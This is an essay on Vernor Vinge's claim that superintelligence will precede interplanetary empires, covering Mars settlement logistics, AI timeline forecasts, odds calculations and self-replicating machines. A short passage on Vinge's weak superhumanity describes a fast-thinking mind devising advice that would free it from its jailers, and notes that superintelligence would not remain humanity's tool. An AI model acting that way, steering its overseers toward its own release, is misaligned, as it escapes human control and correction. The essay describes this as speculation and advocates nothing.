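# Space empires and superintelligence: which comes first, and what follows

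## Vinge's remark about empires in space

A space empire, in the loose science-fiction sense, is a civilisation that spreads over several worlds. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual work. Neither exists yet, and people have mostly thought about them separately, treating space empires as a matter of rockets and superintelligence as a matter of computers. In 1993 Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and novelist, considered them together and drew a gloomy conclusion for anyone who hoped humans would rule the planets.

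Vinge made the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored that March. "Once, galactic empires might have seemed a Post-Human domain," he wrote. "Now, sadly, even interplanetary ones are." A post-human domain here is something that belongs to minds greater than human ones, not to people as they are now. The remark is almost an aside, but it can mean several quite different things, some much easier to believe than others.

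Vinge's main prediction in the paper was that technology would produce entities with greater than human intelligence. He described four ways this could happen. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks could wake up together with their users; people and computers could become so closely linked that each pair counted as superhuman; or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. He called the event the Singularity because at that point people must discard the models they use to think about the future.

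Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making claims of this sort for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, which appeared with the essay in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still thought the range reasonable. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that range remain, and forecasters disagree about whether the event will happen by then.

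The remark about empires comes in a passage on writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. Vinge thought these writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their strangest material millions of years ahead. Here Vinge cites Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), whose narrator leaves his body and meets collective minds and vast interstellar empires, according to the publisher's description in Global Grey's *Star Maker*. Now the writers found that careful extrapolation reached the unknowable in the near future. Vinge had made the same complaint in a short 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He wrote that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century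 ahead needed a nuclear war in between. By 1993 he had extended the complaint to interplanetary stories.

A future might be possible and still make a bad novel, because readers need characters they can follow, so a novelist's difficulty is not evidence about the world. Not every reader felt the wall, either. A reviewer for the magazine Reactor thought the Singularity was a terrific idea for a story and did not believe it was a problem. Whether the wall is real depends on what machines will do, and Vinge based his view of that on the hardware trend and an argument about machines that design machines.

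### The empires that people ran

SF Encyclopedia's *Galactic Empires* traces the idea back to 1900, when Robert W. Cole imagined Queen Victoria's empire extending to the stars. The version that lasted was Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, published as magazine stories between 1942 and 1950. Asimov took Edward Gibbon's account of the fall of Rome and set it in the future. In the stories, an empire of 25 million planets, by the count in EBSCO's *The Foundation Trilogy by Isaac Asimov*, is about to collapse. Hari Seldon, a mathematician who has worked out how to predict the behaviour of large populations, sets up a colony to lessen the damage.

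Other writers adopted the setting because it gave them as many Earth-like worlds as their plots required, and they could put ordinary human characters on every one. In 1971, Donald Wollheim summarized the futures of magazine science fiction as a common pattern of eight stages, three of which covered the rise and fall of the Galactic Empire. SF Encyclopedia notes that humans almost always rule these empires, and that few authors invented new politics for them. Very often the model is the United States on a larger scale.

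The galactic empire assumes that engineers master travel between the stars while nobody, over thousands of years, builds or becomes anything much more intelligent than a human. If superintelligence does arrive, the emperor has no obvious job. Even Seldon's calculation is the sort of work people would give to a superintelligence. The machine probably would not remain an assistant, either, since Vinge thought it would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

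### Good's argument, and two kinds of superhuman mind

Before Vinge, the statistician I. J. Good argued that one clever machine could lead to runaway growth in machine intelligence. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep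 it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve or how capable they would become. Suppose each machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself. After ten generations, the machines are about 58 times as capable as the first. But if each improvement is harder than the last, the gains might instead halve each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever without exceeding 2.4 times their starting ability. An explosion requires gains closer to the steady 50%, and nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees them.

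Vinge also claimed that each round of improvement would take less time than the last. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits within two years. He supported the claim with an analogy. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads instead of on living animals. Machines that ran the same kind of mental trial much faster would be to people what people are to the lower animals, and developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might arrive within a century.

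Vinge did not claim to know how fast the transition to superhuman control would happen. In his 2003 notes he described a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff", which takes decades and perhaps more than a century. The speed matters for space empires because people might be able to build towns on Mars within a century, but they could not even get there in a few hundred hours.

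Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster, such as a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so has years to devise advice that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which speed alone does not produce. To illustrate this, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence implicitly assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would come.

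An empire of weakly superhuman minds might be fairly easy to recognise. Its citizens would think like people and want roughly what people want, but their politics would move too fast for ordinary humans to follow. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. An empire of such minds would be harder to recognise, because it is unclear who would count as the emperor or how many subjects there would be.

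### The bag of tricks

Vinge still wrote novels about the far future, and in each one he needed some device to keep a superintelligence from taking over the plot.

The device in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is the "bobble", which *Murder in deep time* (2009), a review of the book, describes as an impenetrable mirrored sphere around a piece of space. Time stands still inside. People who were in bobbles when the Singularity came miss it and emerge on an Earth that SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* compares to an abandoned playground. The survivors have a murder to solve and do not know where the rest of humanity went, so the book never shows the Singularity, though it is central to the story.

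*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes physics instead. Vinge divided the Galaxy into four concentric regions, the Zones of Thought, each with its own limit on minds and machines. Intelligence cannot exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. Around them lies the Slow Zone, which contains the Earth and allows only limited artificial intelligence and nothing faster than light. Further out is the Beyond, where machines can be superhuman and ships easily travel faster than light, and past that is the Transcend, where minds are nearly godlike. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) presents the Zones as Vinge's solution to a problem he had created for himself, since his own best guesses about the future led to a world he could not describe. Confining the strongest minds to particular regions of space lets him include superintelligence in the same book as characters with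 human-level minds.

A later novel in the same universe, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, where rival human factions travel between stars under ordinary physics. In notes for a talk at Accelerating Change 2005, Vinge (2005) cited the novel as an example of a world where software never got good enough for a Singularity and programmers pick through code thousands of years old.

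Vinge acknowledged in the 2003 notes to his essay that science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible, or for keeping them away from the story. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry lists examples by other authors, including Frank Herbert's *Dune*, whose galactic society has banned thinking machines, and Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, in which characters who have kept their essential humanity watch the Singularity from outside.

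Several of the tricks are also forecasts, and only the Zones have no known counterpart in the real Galaxy. Governments could try a ban, but Vinge did not think it would hold, because automation gives such a large advantage in trade and war that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. A great disaster could also prevent the Singularity. Or software might fail to keep up with hardware, which he came to regard as the strongest argument against the Singularity. In 2003 he expressed that possibility as a half-joking law that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this law, a computer's power would have to rise from a million units to a million million to double what its programs could do. He advised people to watch large software projects and attempts to apply biological models to massively parallel machines. Neural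 networks have since taken roughly the second approach.

### How big a retreat

The step from galactic empires down to interplanetary ones is enormous, and one common way to measure it is by energy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they use. In the version of his scale now usually given, a Type I civilisation uses about as much energy as its planet receives from its star, a Type II uses the whole output of a star, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy. The Sun gives out roughly two billion times the energy that falls on the Earth, and the Galaxy holds more than a hundred billion stars. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, around one part in nine thousand of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it has not reached Type I.

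Asimov's emperors ruled a territory on the scale of a Type III civilization, whether or not they used that much energy. An interplanetary empire could be tiny by comparison. A few towns on Mars and some mines in the asteroid belt might use less power than one large country does today. Vinge still did not expect unaided people to build even an empire that small.

The other measure is distance, which is easiest to grasp as the time light takes to cover it. Nothing known travels faster than light, so this is also the shortest time in which a message or order could arrive.

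| From the Earth to | Distance | Light-time, one way |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Neptune | about 4.5 billion km | about 4 hours |
| The nearest star, Proxima Centauri | about 40 trillion km | 4.2 years |
| *Width of the Galaxy, edge to edge* | about a billion billion km | about 100,000 years |

The nearest star beyond the Sun is about nine thousand times further away than Neptune, the outermost planet. A government that could get replies from anywhere in the solar system overnight would wait more than eight years for one from that star.

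### What the remark could mean

The plainest reading of Vinge's remark, which this report calls the timing claim, is that superintelligence will exist before any interplanetary civilisation does. Vinge took this view himself ten years later in Jayme Lynn Blaschke's interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003). He said that interstellar and even interplanetary empires now "appear likely to be post-human-era events", and that this was sad because neither he nor his readers were post-human.

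The timing claim would be false if people established a self-sufficient settlement on another world before superintelligence existed. A settlement is self-sufficient if it could survive and replace all its equipment without supplies from Earth, so a research base that depends on cargo would not count. If 2030 passed without a superhuman machine, Vinge's dates would be wrong, but his claim about the order could still be right. A soft takeoff would make the claim harder to test, since a settlement might become self-sufficient during a transition whose beginning and end nobody can agree on.

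The builder claim is stronger, holding that only a superintelligence could build and run an interplanetary civilisation, however long people had to try. If it is true, superintelligence must come first, so a human settlement that came first would disprove both claims. But superintelligence could come first even if the builder claim is false. Computers might simply improve faster than rockets, while people could still settle Mars by themselves in another few centuries.

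There is little sign that Vinge believed the builder claim, although he did tell Blaschke that he found a plausible interstellar civilisation from before the Singularity a little hard to imagine. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered a future in which the necessary software never works, and people still settle the asteroid belt and, over a very long time, the stars. Even low speeds would be enough, given patience, and the radio technology of the 1980s would keep the scattered settlements in touch. The bottleneck he named was the cost of lifting cargo off the Earth, not a lack of intelligence. So his difficulty in imagining human interstellar travellers was probably about timing again, since he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive before the ships were ready. He did allow that after twenty or fifty thousand years the species might well become something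 greater anyway, in which case a civilisation founded by humans could become post-human without any sudden event.

That leaves the foresight claim, that people today cannot predict what such a civilisation would be like. It fits the "opaque wall" best, and Vinge repeated it more often than the others, though not always as strongly. He told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity was "intrinsically unknowable". Two years later, in his notes for the Accelerating Change talk, he described it only as less knowable than before. In 2007 he wrote that space settlement would probably matter after a Singularity too, but "embedded in inconceivabilities".

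To refute the foresight claim outright, somebody would have to write a detailed forecast now and have it come true, and nobody can check it until the civilisation exists. But the absolute version of the claim already looks too strong. If no signal outruns light, then no order from the Earth will reach Neptune in much under four hours, whoever gives it, and that is a prediction about a post-human empire. Vinge also made predictions when he described minds that merge and divide. None of this undermines the weaker version, that the civilisation's aims and politics are beyond human guessing. But that version may hold even without superintelligence. SF Encyclopedia reports that some people argue earlier cultures could not have predicted the networked present, and Robert Cole, who in 1900 imagined the British Empire among the stars, is a fair example in support of their argument.

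## Whether space settlement or superintelligence comes first

Testing the timing claim requires estimating when people could have a space settlement that no longer needs the Earth, and when superintelligence could exist. Both dates are hard to estimate because most published plans for settlement come from one company that wants to build it, and most AI forecasts concern something short of superintelligence.

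### What a settlement would need

Ships can travel to Mars at a reasonable cost only when the planets are in the right positions. The Earth circles the Sun in 12 months and Mars takes about 22.6, so the Earth gains a full lap on Mars, and a launch window opens, about every 26 months. The trip takes around six months. If a vital part breaks just after a window closes, the settlers could wait more than two and a half years for a new one. Only about nine windows open in twenty years, so engineers have few chances to land something, see what goes wrong and send a better version.

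SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk founded, estimates on its undated web page *Mars & Beyond* that a self-sufficient city on Mars would need more than a million people and millions of tonnes of cargo. Carrying them would take several thousand Starships, with more than ten launches a day. Starship is a giant rocket that SpaceX is now testing, meant to be fully reusable and to lift 100 tonnes to Earth orbit.

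By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put a total of about 7,400 tonnes into orbit, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public. One million tonnes is 135 times as much, and all of it would have to land on Mars. At the 2025 rate of 2,213 tonnes a year, just lifting that much to Earth orbit would take about 450 years. But the yearly total grew by around 35% a year between 2023 and 2025. If that growth continued, SpaceX would be lifting a million tonnes a year by about 2045, although much of it would be fuel, since a Starship has to refuel in orbit before leaving for Mars.

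Estimates of the price of shipping cargo to Mars differ by a factor of 200. SpaceX advertises early cargo flights to the Martian surface at $100 million a tonne. At that price, a million tonnes would cost $100 trillion, not far below annual world output. Donofrio (2021), in *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony*, assumed $500 a kilogram, at which the same cargo would cost half a trillion dollars. The advertised price would surely fall if thousands of ships flew, but it would have to fall by 99.5% to reach Donofrio's figure. Donofrio thought that Mars had all the raw materials a colony needed, but still treated the colony's economics as an open question.

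Settlers would also have to grow their own food. At a kilogram of dried food a day, one person eats about 0.8 tonnes between launch windows, and delivering that would cost $80 million at the advertised price. TRT World's *Mission impossible* (2025) cites the European Space Agency as saying that astronauts in orbit still get all their food from Earth. To do without deliveries, settlers would need plants and machines that turn their waste and breath back into food, water and air, losing almost nothing. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) describes human trials of such closed systems as "plagued with problems". In the best-known trial, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a huge glasshouse in Arizona, for two years from 1991. The oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in.

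The article also quotes Robin Wordsworth, a planetary scientist at Harvard, who says that supporting one person in an industrialised country typically takes 3 to 10 hectares of land. At that rate, a million people would need 30,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, an area between the sizes of Belgium and Iceland, and on Mars the farmland would need a roof. Settlers could manage with much less land, because these figures include forest to absorb the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, but nobody has yet shown how much less.

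Published figures for the population a settlement needs range from about ten people to a million, largely because researchers were answering different questions. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulates colonists with four personality types keeping a base running. The researchers tried starting populations from 10 to 170 over 28 simulated years. They set ten as the smallest stable colony because four jobs (air, water, food and waste) never stop, each job takes two skills, and somebody has to deal with disasters. They then looked for the smallest workable starting population among those below 50. Their colonists have plenty of resources, however, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no real Mars colony to compare with the model. The simulation covers how a crew gets along, and its colonists never have to build a replacement for the base.

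SpaceX does not explain its figure of a million, but a settlement that makes everything itself would need a lot of people. Computer chips and medicines are probably the hardest products to make. A chip factory needs extremely pure chemicals and machines that only a few firms on Earth can build, and a hospital uses hundreds of drugs, each with its own ingredients and process. No country of a million people makes all its own chips and medicines, so even a million settlers might be too few unless machines did most of the work. Even SpaceX, with access to all of Earth's industry, relies on other firms for key components and is only starting a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel. Chips are light, so settlers could bring decades' worth and appear self-sufficient until they ran out.

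### What SpaceX and NASA plan

Nobody has stood on another world since 1972. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 as part of Artemis, NASA's programme to return people there. KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) describes NASA's next plans. In 2027 astronauts will practise docking in Earth orbit with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin are building. Two astronauts could land on the Moon as soon as 2028, on Artemis IV, and NASA then wants a staffed base near the lunar south pole. The base would depend on cargo from the Earth, so it would not refute the timing claim.

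SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, which the company's Mars plans also depend on. In October, a decade after Musk publicly unveiled his plans for Starship, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reported that it had reached orbit. SpaceX still has to show that Starship can refuel in orbit, which means moving very cold liquids between ships in near-weightlessness before too much boils away. On 3 November, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the number of refuelling flights for Artemis IV was still unknown, and that the refuelling would take place in two separate orbits.

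SpaceX has also put the Moon ahead of Mars. In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027 and that Mars would have to wait, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *SpaceX Puts Mars on Hold, Pivots to Moon Landing by 2027* (Reyner, 2026). Musk had called the Moon a "distraction" a year earlier. Now he wrote that a "self-growing city" there might take less than ten years and that Mars would take "20+" years (*Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). He said SpaceX would start on the Mars city in "about 5 to 7 years" (*Musk says SpaceX focused on building self-growing city on Moon*, Arab News, 2026).

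A city on the Moon would refute the timing claim just as well as one on Mars, provided it could survive alone. Ships can reach the Moon in days and need not wait two years for a launch window, as ships to Mars must, so builders could learn much faster there. But the Moon has very little carbon or nitrogen, which people and crops need, so a city could grow quickly there and still depend on Earth for these elements.

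Musk has a poor record of predicting dates for Mars. The earlier dates below come from TRT World, Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* and *SpaceX will start launching Starships to Mars in 2026, Elon Musk says*, except for the last row, which comes from the February posts.

| Year | What Musk expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | SpaceX reaches Mars within a decade | No SpaceX mission to Mars |
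| 2016 | A landing by 2018 | Missed |
| 2016 | Cargo in 2022 and a crew in 2024 | Both missed |
| 2024 | Starships to Mars in 2026, crews in 2028, a self-sustaining city in about 20 years | SpaceX has dropped the 2026 flights |
| 2026 | Work on a Mars city starts in 5 to 7 years, and the city takes more than 20 | Too early to tell |

The projected date for a Mars city has slipped, since the city was about 20 years away in 2024 and still at least 20 years away in 2026. The launch dates on SpaceX's website have slipped too. An earlier version of its *Mars & Beyond* page had the first Starships leaving for Mars in 2026, while the newer one offers cargo flights "no earlier than 2028". Even that may be optimistic, since *Musk Embraces the Moon* interprets Musk's February post as saying that the first flights will leave in five to seven years.

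Still, SpaceX has often delivered things that other companies never did, even if it delivered them late. Its filing cites a NASA estimate that the first Falcon 9, its main working rocket, cut the cost of reaching orbit from a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram to about $2,700. Engineers have since learned to land the rocket's first stage and fly it again, in one case 34 times. A forecaster who ignored Musk's dates altogether would have failed to predict these advances.

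The filing is much more cautious than Musk's posts. SpaceX warns in it that timelines for goals such as a lunar economy and industry on other planets "may be difficult or impossible to determine", and lists transport to Mars and manufacturing there among industries that "do not exist today". Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are probably a little too pessimistic. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's board has also promised Musk a billion shares if the company reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. The promise is more a sign of ambition than a forecast, and a colony that depended on imports would still meet the condition as Fortune quotes it.

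### What AI forecasters expect

Most AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. Forecast dates can shift by decades depending on the exact definition.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047. The experts therefore gave AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of the 80%, and their even-odds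 date would be later. The institute also warned, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In late July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI much sooner, with forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stronger kind. The weak kind must pass a few tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. The stronger kind must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it, write working programs, answer exam questions in many subjects and assemble a model car with a robot. A machine might pass all these tests and still be mediocre at a job such as law, which probably explains part of the 18-year gap between Metaculus and the expert panel.

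Researchers also extrapolate from measured trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 28 months.

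That extrapolation may not hold. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can be sure the trend continued past that point. Succeeding half the time is also too low a standard for a lot of work, such as running a life-support system, where failure could kill everyone who depends on it. And software tasks with clear scores are easier to automate than messy jobs in the physical world.

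A forecast for AGI also gives only the earliest date for superintelligence. A machine that just met the institute's definition of AGI would outperform 90% of professionals in each field, while a superintelligence would far surpass all of them. Superintelligence might follow AGI within a year or two if Good's intelligence explosion happens, or take decades if it does not.

### Working out the odds

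A simple calculation shows how these dates affect the order. Suppose a self-sufficient settlement and superintelligence each have a fixed chance of arriving each year, and neither affects the other. The median wait for the settlement is set at 50 years, giving it even odds of existing by 2076. This is a guess, but a fairly generous one, since Musk himself says a city on Mars would take more than 20 years. The median wait for superintelligence is set at 10 years, which ends a little after the later Metaculus date.

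A median wait of 50 years works out at about a 1.4% chance each year, and a median wait of 10 years at about 6.7%. The chance that the settlement comes first is its share of the total, 1.4 out of 8.1, or about 17%. The shares depend only on the median waits, so there is a shortcut:

Chance that the settlement comes first = AI wait ÷ (AI wait + settlement wait) = 10 ÷ (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

If the median wait for superintelligence is instead 24 years, matching the experts' date of 2050, the chance becomes 24 ÷ 74, or about 32%.

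Both figures are too high, because a fixed yearly chance allows the settlement to appear almost immediately. It gives a 1.4% chance of a self-sufficient settlement by next year and a 13% chance within ten years, even though SpaceX may not start on its Mars city for most of that decade. A better version sets the chance to zero for the first 20 years and fixes a yearly chance after that, keeping the median at 50 years. With a 10-year median for superintelligence, there is a 25% chance that it has not arrived after those 20 years. From then on, the settlement has a median of 30 more years and superintelligence 10, so the settlement comes first in a quarter of those cases, and its overall chance is about 6%. With a 24-year median for superintelligence, the same steps give about 25%.

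One could also add a delay for superintelligence, since it probably cannot arrive next week. That delay would be much shorter than the one for space settlement, because AI companies release new models every few months and do not have to wait for a launch window to Mars.

### AI would speed up settlement

The calculation also wrongly treats the two arrivals as independent. If superintelligence existed in 2040, it could help design the life support, robots and chip factories that settlers lack. A settlement in 2050 would then be quite likely, but it would come second. In many of the futures where people settle Mars early, superintelligence has therefore already arrived, so settlement comes first less often than the calculation suggests.

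AI that falls short of superintelligence could also help people settle Mars. Centauri Dreams argues that robots and AI will be first into any new territory and may help people to follow. A fleet of competent construction robots would make settlement easier, especially if they could build more robots from local material. But AI that is good at engineering would probably be good at AI research as well, so it might also bring superintelligence closer.

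Space settlement and superintelligence are closely linked at SpaceX, which acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. SpaceX has the most ambitious plans for Mars of any company, but it was putting far more money into AI. Its accounts for the first three months of 2026 show $7.7 billion of capital spending on AI and $1.1 billion on its space business, plus $0.9 billion for research and development on Starship.

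SpaceX also wants to use Starship to launch AI data centres. In the filing, it aims to put 100 gigawatts of computing power into orbit each year, which would require launching about a million tonnes a year. Its two large data centres on Earth together have about one gigawatt. If the plan worked, SpaceX would have the rockets to supply a city on Mars, but it would also be adding about a hundred times its present computing power every year. More computing power does not guarantee superintelligence, but it would be strange to assume that rockets improve that much while AI does not improve at all.

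Governments might ban the most powerful AI but not rockets, which would give people more time to settle space before superintelligence arrives. Vinge doubted that such a ban would hold. A major war could stop both space settlement and AI development.

### If one of them never arrives

Some experts think that current AI methods will not produce AGI, let alone superintelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not a viable route to human-level intelligence. If he is right, METR's trend will at some point stop being a useful guide, and researchers will have to find another method. Finding one could take decades, but superintelligence would still be possible.

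Some critics of human settlement go further and argue that it will never happen. The philosopher Émile P. Torres makes this case in Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, written after SpaceX's first public share sale in 2026. Martian air is too thin to breathe, the soil contains poisonous salts called perchlorates, and the average temperature is about minus 62°C. The surface also receives a lot of radiation because Mars has little atmosphere and no global magnetic field. Torres concludes that "there is no scientifically plausible way for biological humans to colonize Mars", and that any colonists would have to be AI systems or people who had replaced their brains with computer hardware. Torres also doubts that computers can be conscious. If they can't, even a thriving machine colony would not fulfill SpaceX's stated mission of extending "the light of consciousness".

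Most of these hazards only rule out living outdoors. Settlers could breathe air inside sealed buildings, wash the perchlorates out of the soil and live under several metres of rock to block radiation. These measures would be expensive and unpleasant, but none is obviously impossible.

Gravity is harder to deal with, because a roof does not help. Martian gravity is 38% of the Earth's, and the longest that anybody has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon. Nobody knows whether a child could develop normally on Mars. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* calls the idea that people can reproduce and thrive on another planet an untested assumption. If settlers cannot have healthy children on Mars, no amount of cargo will make the settlement self-sufficient. Torres may therefore be right, but no experiment has yet shown it.

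Even then, machines much less capable than a superintelligence might run mines and factories on Mars. They would have reached another planet before superintelligence existed, but this would hardly be the human empire that Vinge was sad to lose.

The calculation can include both the doubt that superintelligence will ever arrive and the doubt that people can build a self-sufficient settlement. With no settlement for 20 years and a 24-year median for superintelligence, the settlement had a 25% chance of coming first. A one-in-five chance that superintelligence never arrives raises this to 40%, because the settlement would come first in those futures. Adding a 50% chance that people can never build a self-sufficient settlement lowers it to 20%. With a 10-year median for superintelligence, the same assumptions give about 13%. Futures in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence account for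 half of the 20% and about four-fifths of the 13%.

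## How self-replicating machines could speed up expansion

The settlement dates above assume that people ship most of what they need from Earth, which could take centuries at present launch rates. A self-replicating machine or factory could speed this up by building copies of itself from local material. Settlers would need to deliver only the first one and wait for it to multiply.

### Copying instead of shipping

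Suppose somebody lands a 1,000-tonne factory on Mars that can build a complete copy of itself in a year, and each copy can do the same. After ten years there are 1,024 factories, weighing about a million tonnes in total. At SpaceX's advertised price, shipping the first factory would cost $100 billion, about a thousandth of the cost of shipping all 1,024.

Nobody has built a factory like this or knows how fast it could copy itself. But if the doubling time (the time in which the stock of machines doubles) stays constant, the time for any amount of growth follows from one formula:

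Time = doubling time × log2(final mass ÷ starting mass)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed, which is about 47 for growth by a factor of 10^14, or a hundred trillion. That much growth would turn the 1,000-tonne factory into 10^17 tonnes of machinery, about a tenth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid.

| Doubling time | Time for 47 doublings |
|---|---|
| One month | 3.9 years |
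| One year | 47 years |
| Five years | 235 years |

The starting mass makes little difference. Sending a million tonnes instead of 1,000 would save only ten of the 47 doublings. Humanity's power use would also have to double only 44 times to match the whole output of the Sun, which is the level of a Type II civilisation on the Kardashev scale.

Doubling times do not stay constant forever, though. In good conditions, a population of the bacterium *E. coli* can double every twenty minutes. At that rate, the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but they run out of food and room first. Machines would run into limits too, and heat is probably one of the hardest to deal with.

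The machines would also have to make nearly all of their own parts. If the factories on Mars imported 1% of their mass, perhaps as computer chips, a million tonnes of factories would need 10,000 tonnes of deliveries, which would be expensive but imaginable. For 10^17 tonnes of factories, the same 1% would be a million billion tonnes, and shipping would again be a problem.

Engineers have designed self-replicating machines on paper. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a preprint from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes two designs from 1980. One is a NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The other is a probe by Robert Freitas that would copy itself at another star. Freitas built on the NASA factory and on an earlier starship study called Daedalus. His probe would run on nuclear fusion and need only basic AI. The part that copies itself would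 weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would collect fuel slowly. At that pace, 47 doublings would take 23,500 years, which is very short compared with the Galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how quickly a civilisation could spread from one solar system to every galaxy it could reach. They used exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any human task. They thought AI and self-replicating machines would plausibly be available "over the next few millennia", so they started their timetable from when those machines exist, without predicting a date.

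The machines first build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Mercury supplies the material because it is close to the Sun and contains a lot of iron. If half the planet's mass were made into collectors covering a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, each square metre would weigh 3.92 kilograms. A sheet of solid iron with that weight would be about half a millimetre thick, which is more than enough for a collector.

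The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy is used to launch material into space, which takes about nine megajoules a kilogram. The rest goes into breaking up and reprocessing the rock, or is lost as waste. The machines take another five years to turn the material into collectors and move them into the right orbits. The new collectors then beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines can launch more material.

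A rough calculation from these figures shows why the process is so fast. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collector facing the Sun receives about nine gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting material. That is enough to throw 33 kilograms off the planet every second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this makes 134 square kilometres of collectors, so five years of lifting provides about 670 times the original area. Six rounds of growth at this rate would take 30 years and produce about twice the area of the full swarm. This is close to the 31 years and 85 days that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate for taking the whole planet apart.

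The swarm needs about 55 doublings to grow from one square kilometre to its full size, so to finish in 31 years it has to double about every seven months. The five years is not the doubling time. If it were, the job would take about 276 years.

The machines would remove only about 1% of Mercury in the first 27 years and most of the planet in the last four, because a stock of collectors that doubles every seven months grows more than a hundredfold in four years.

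### Launching probes to other galaxies

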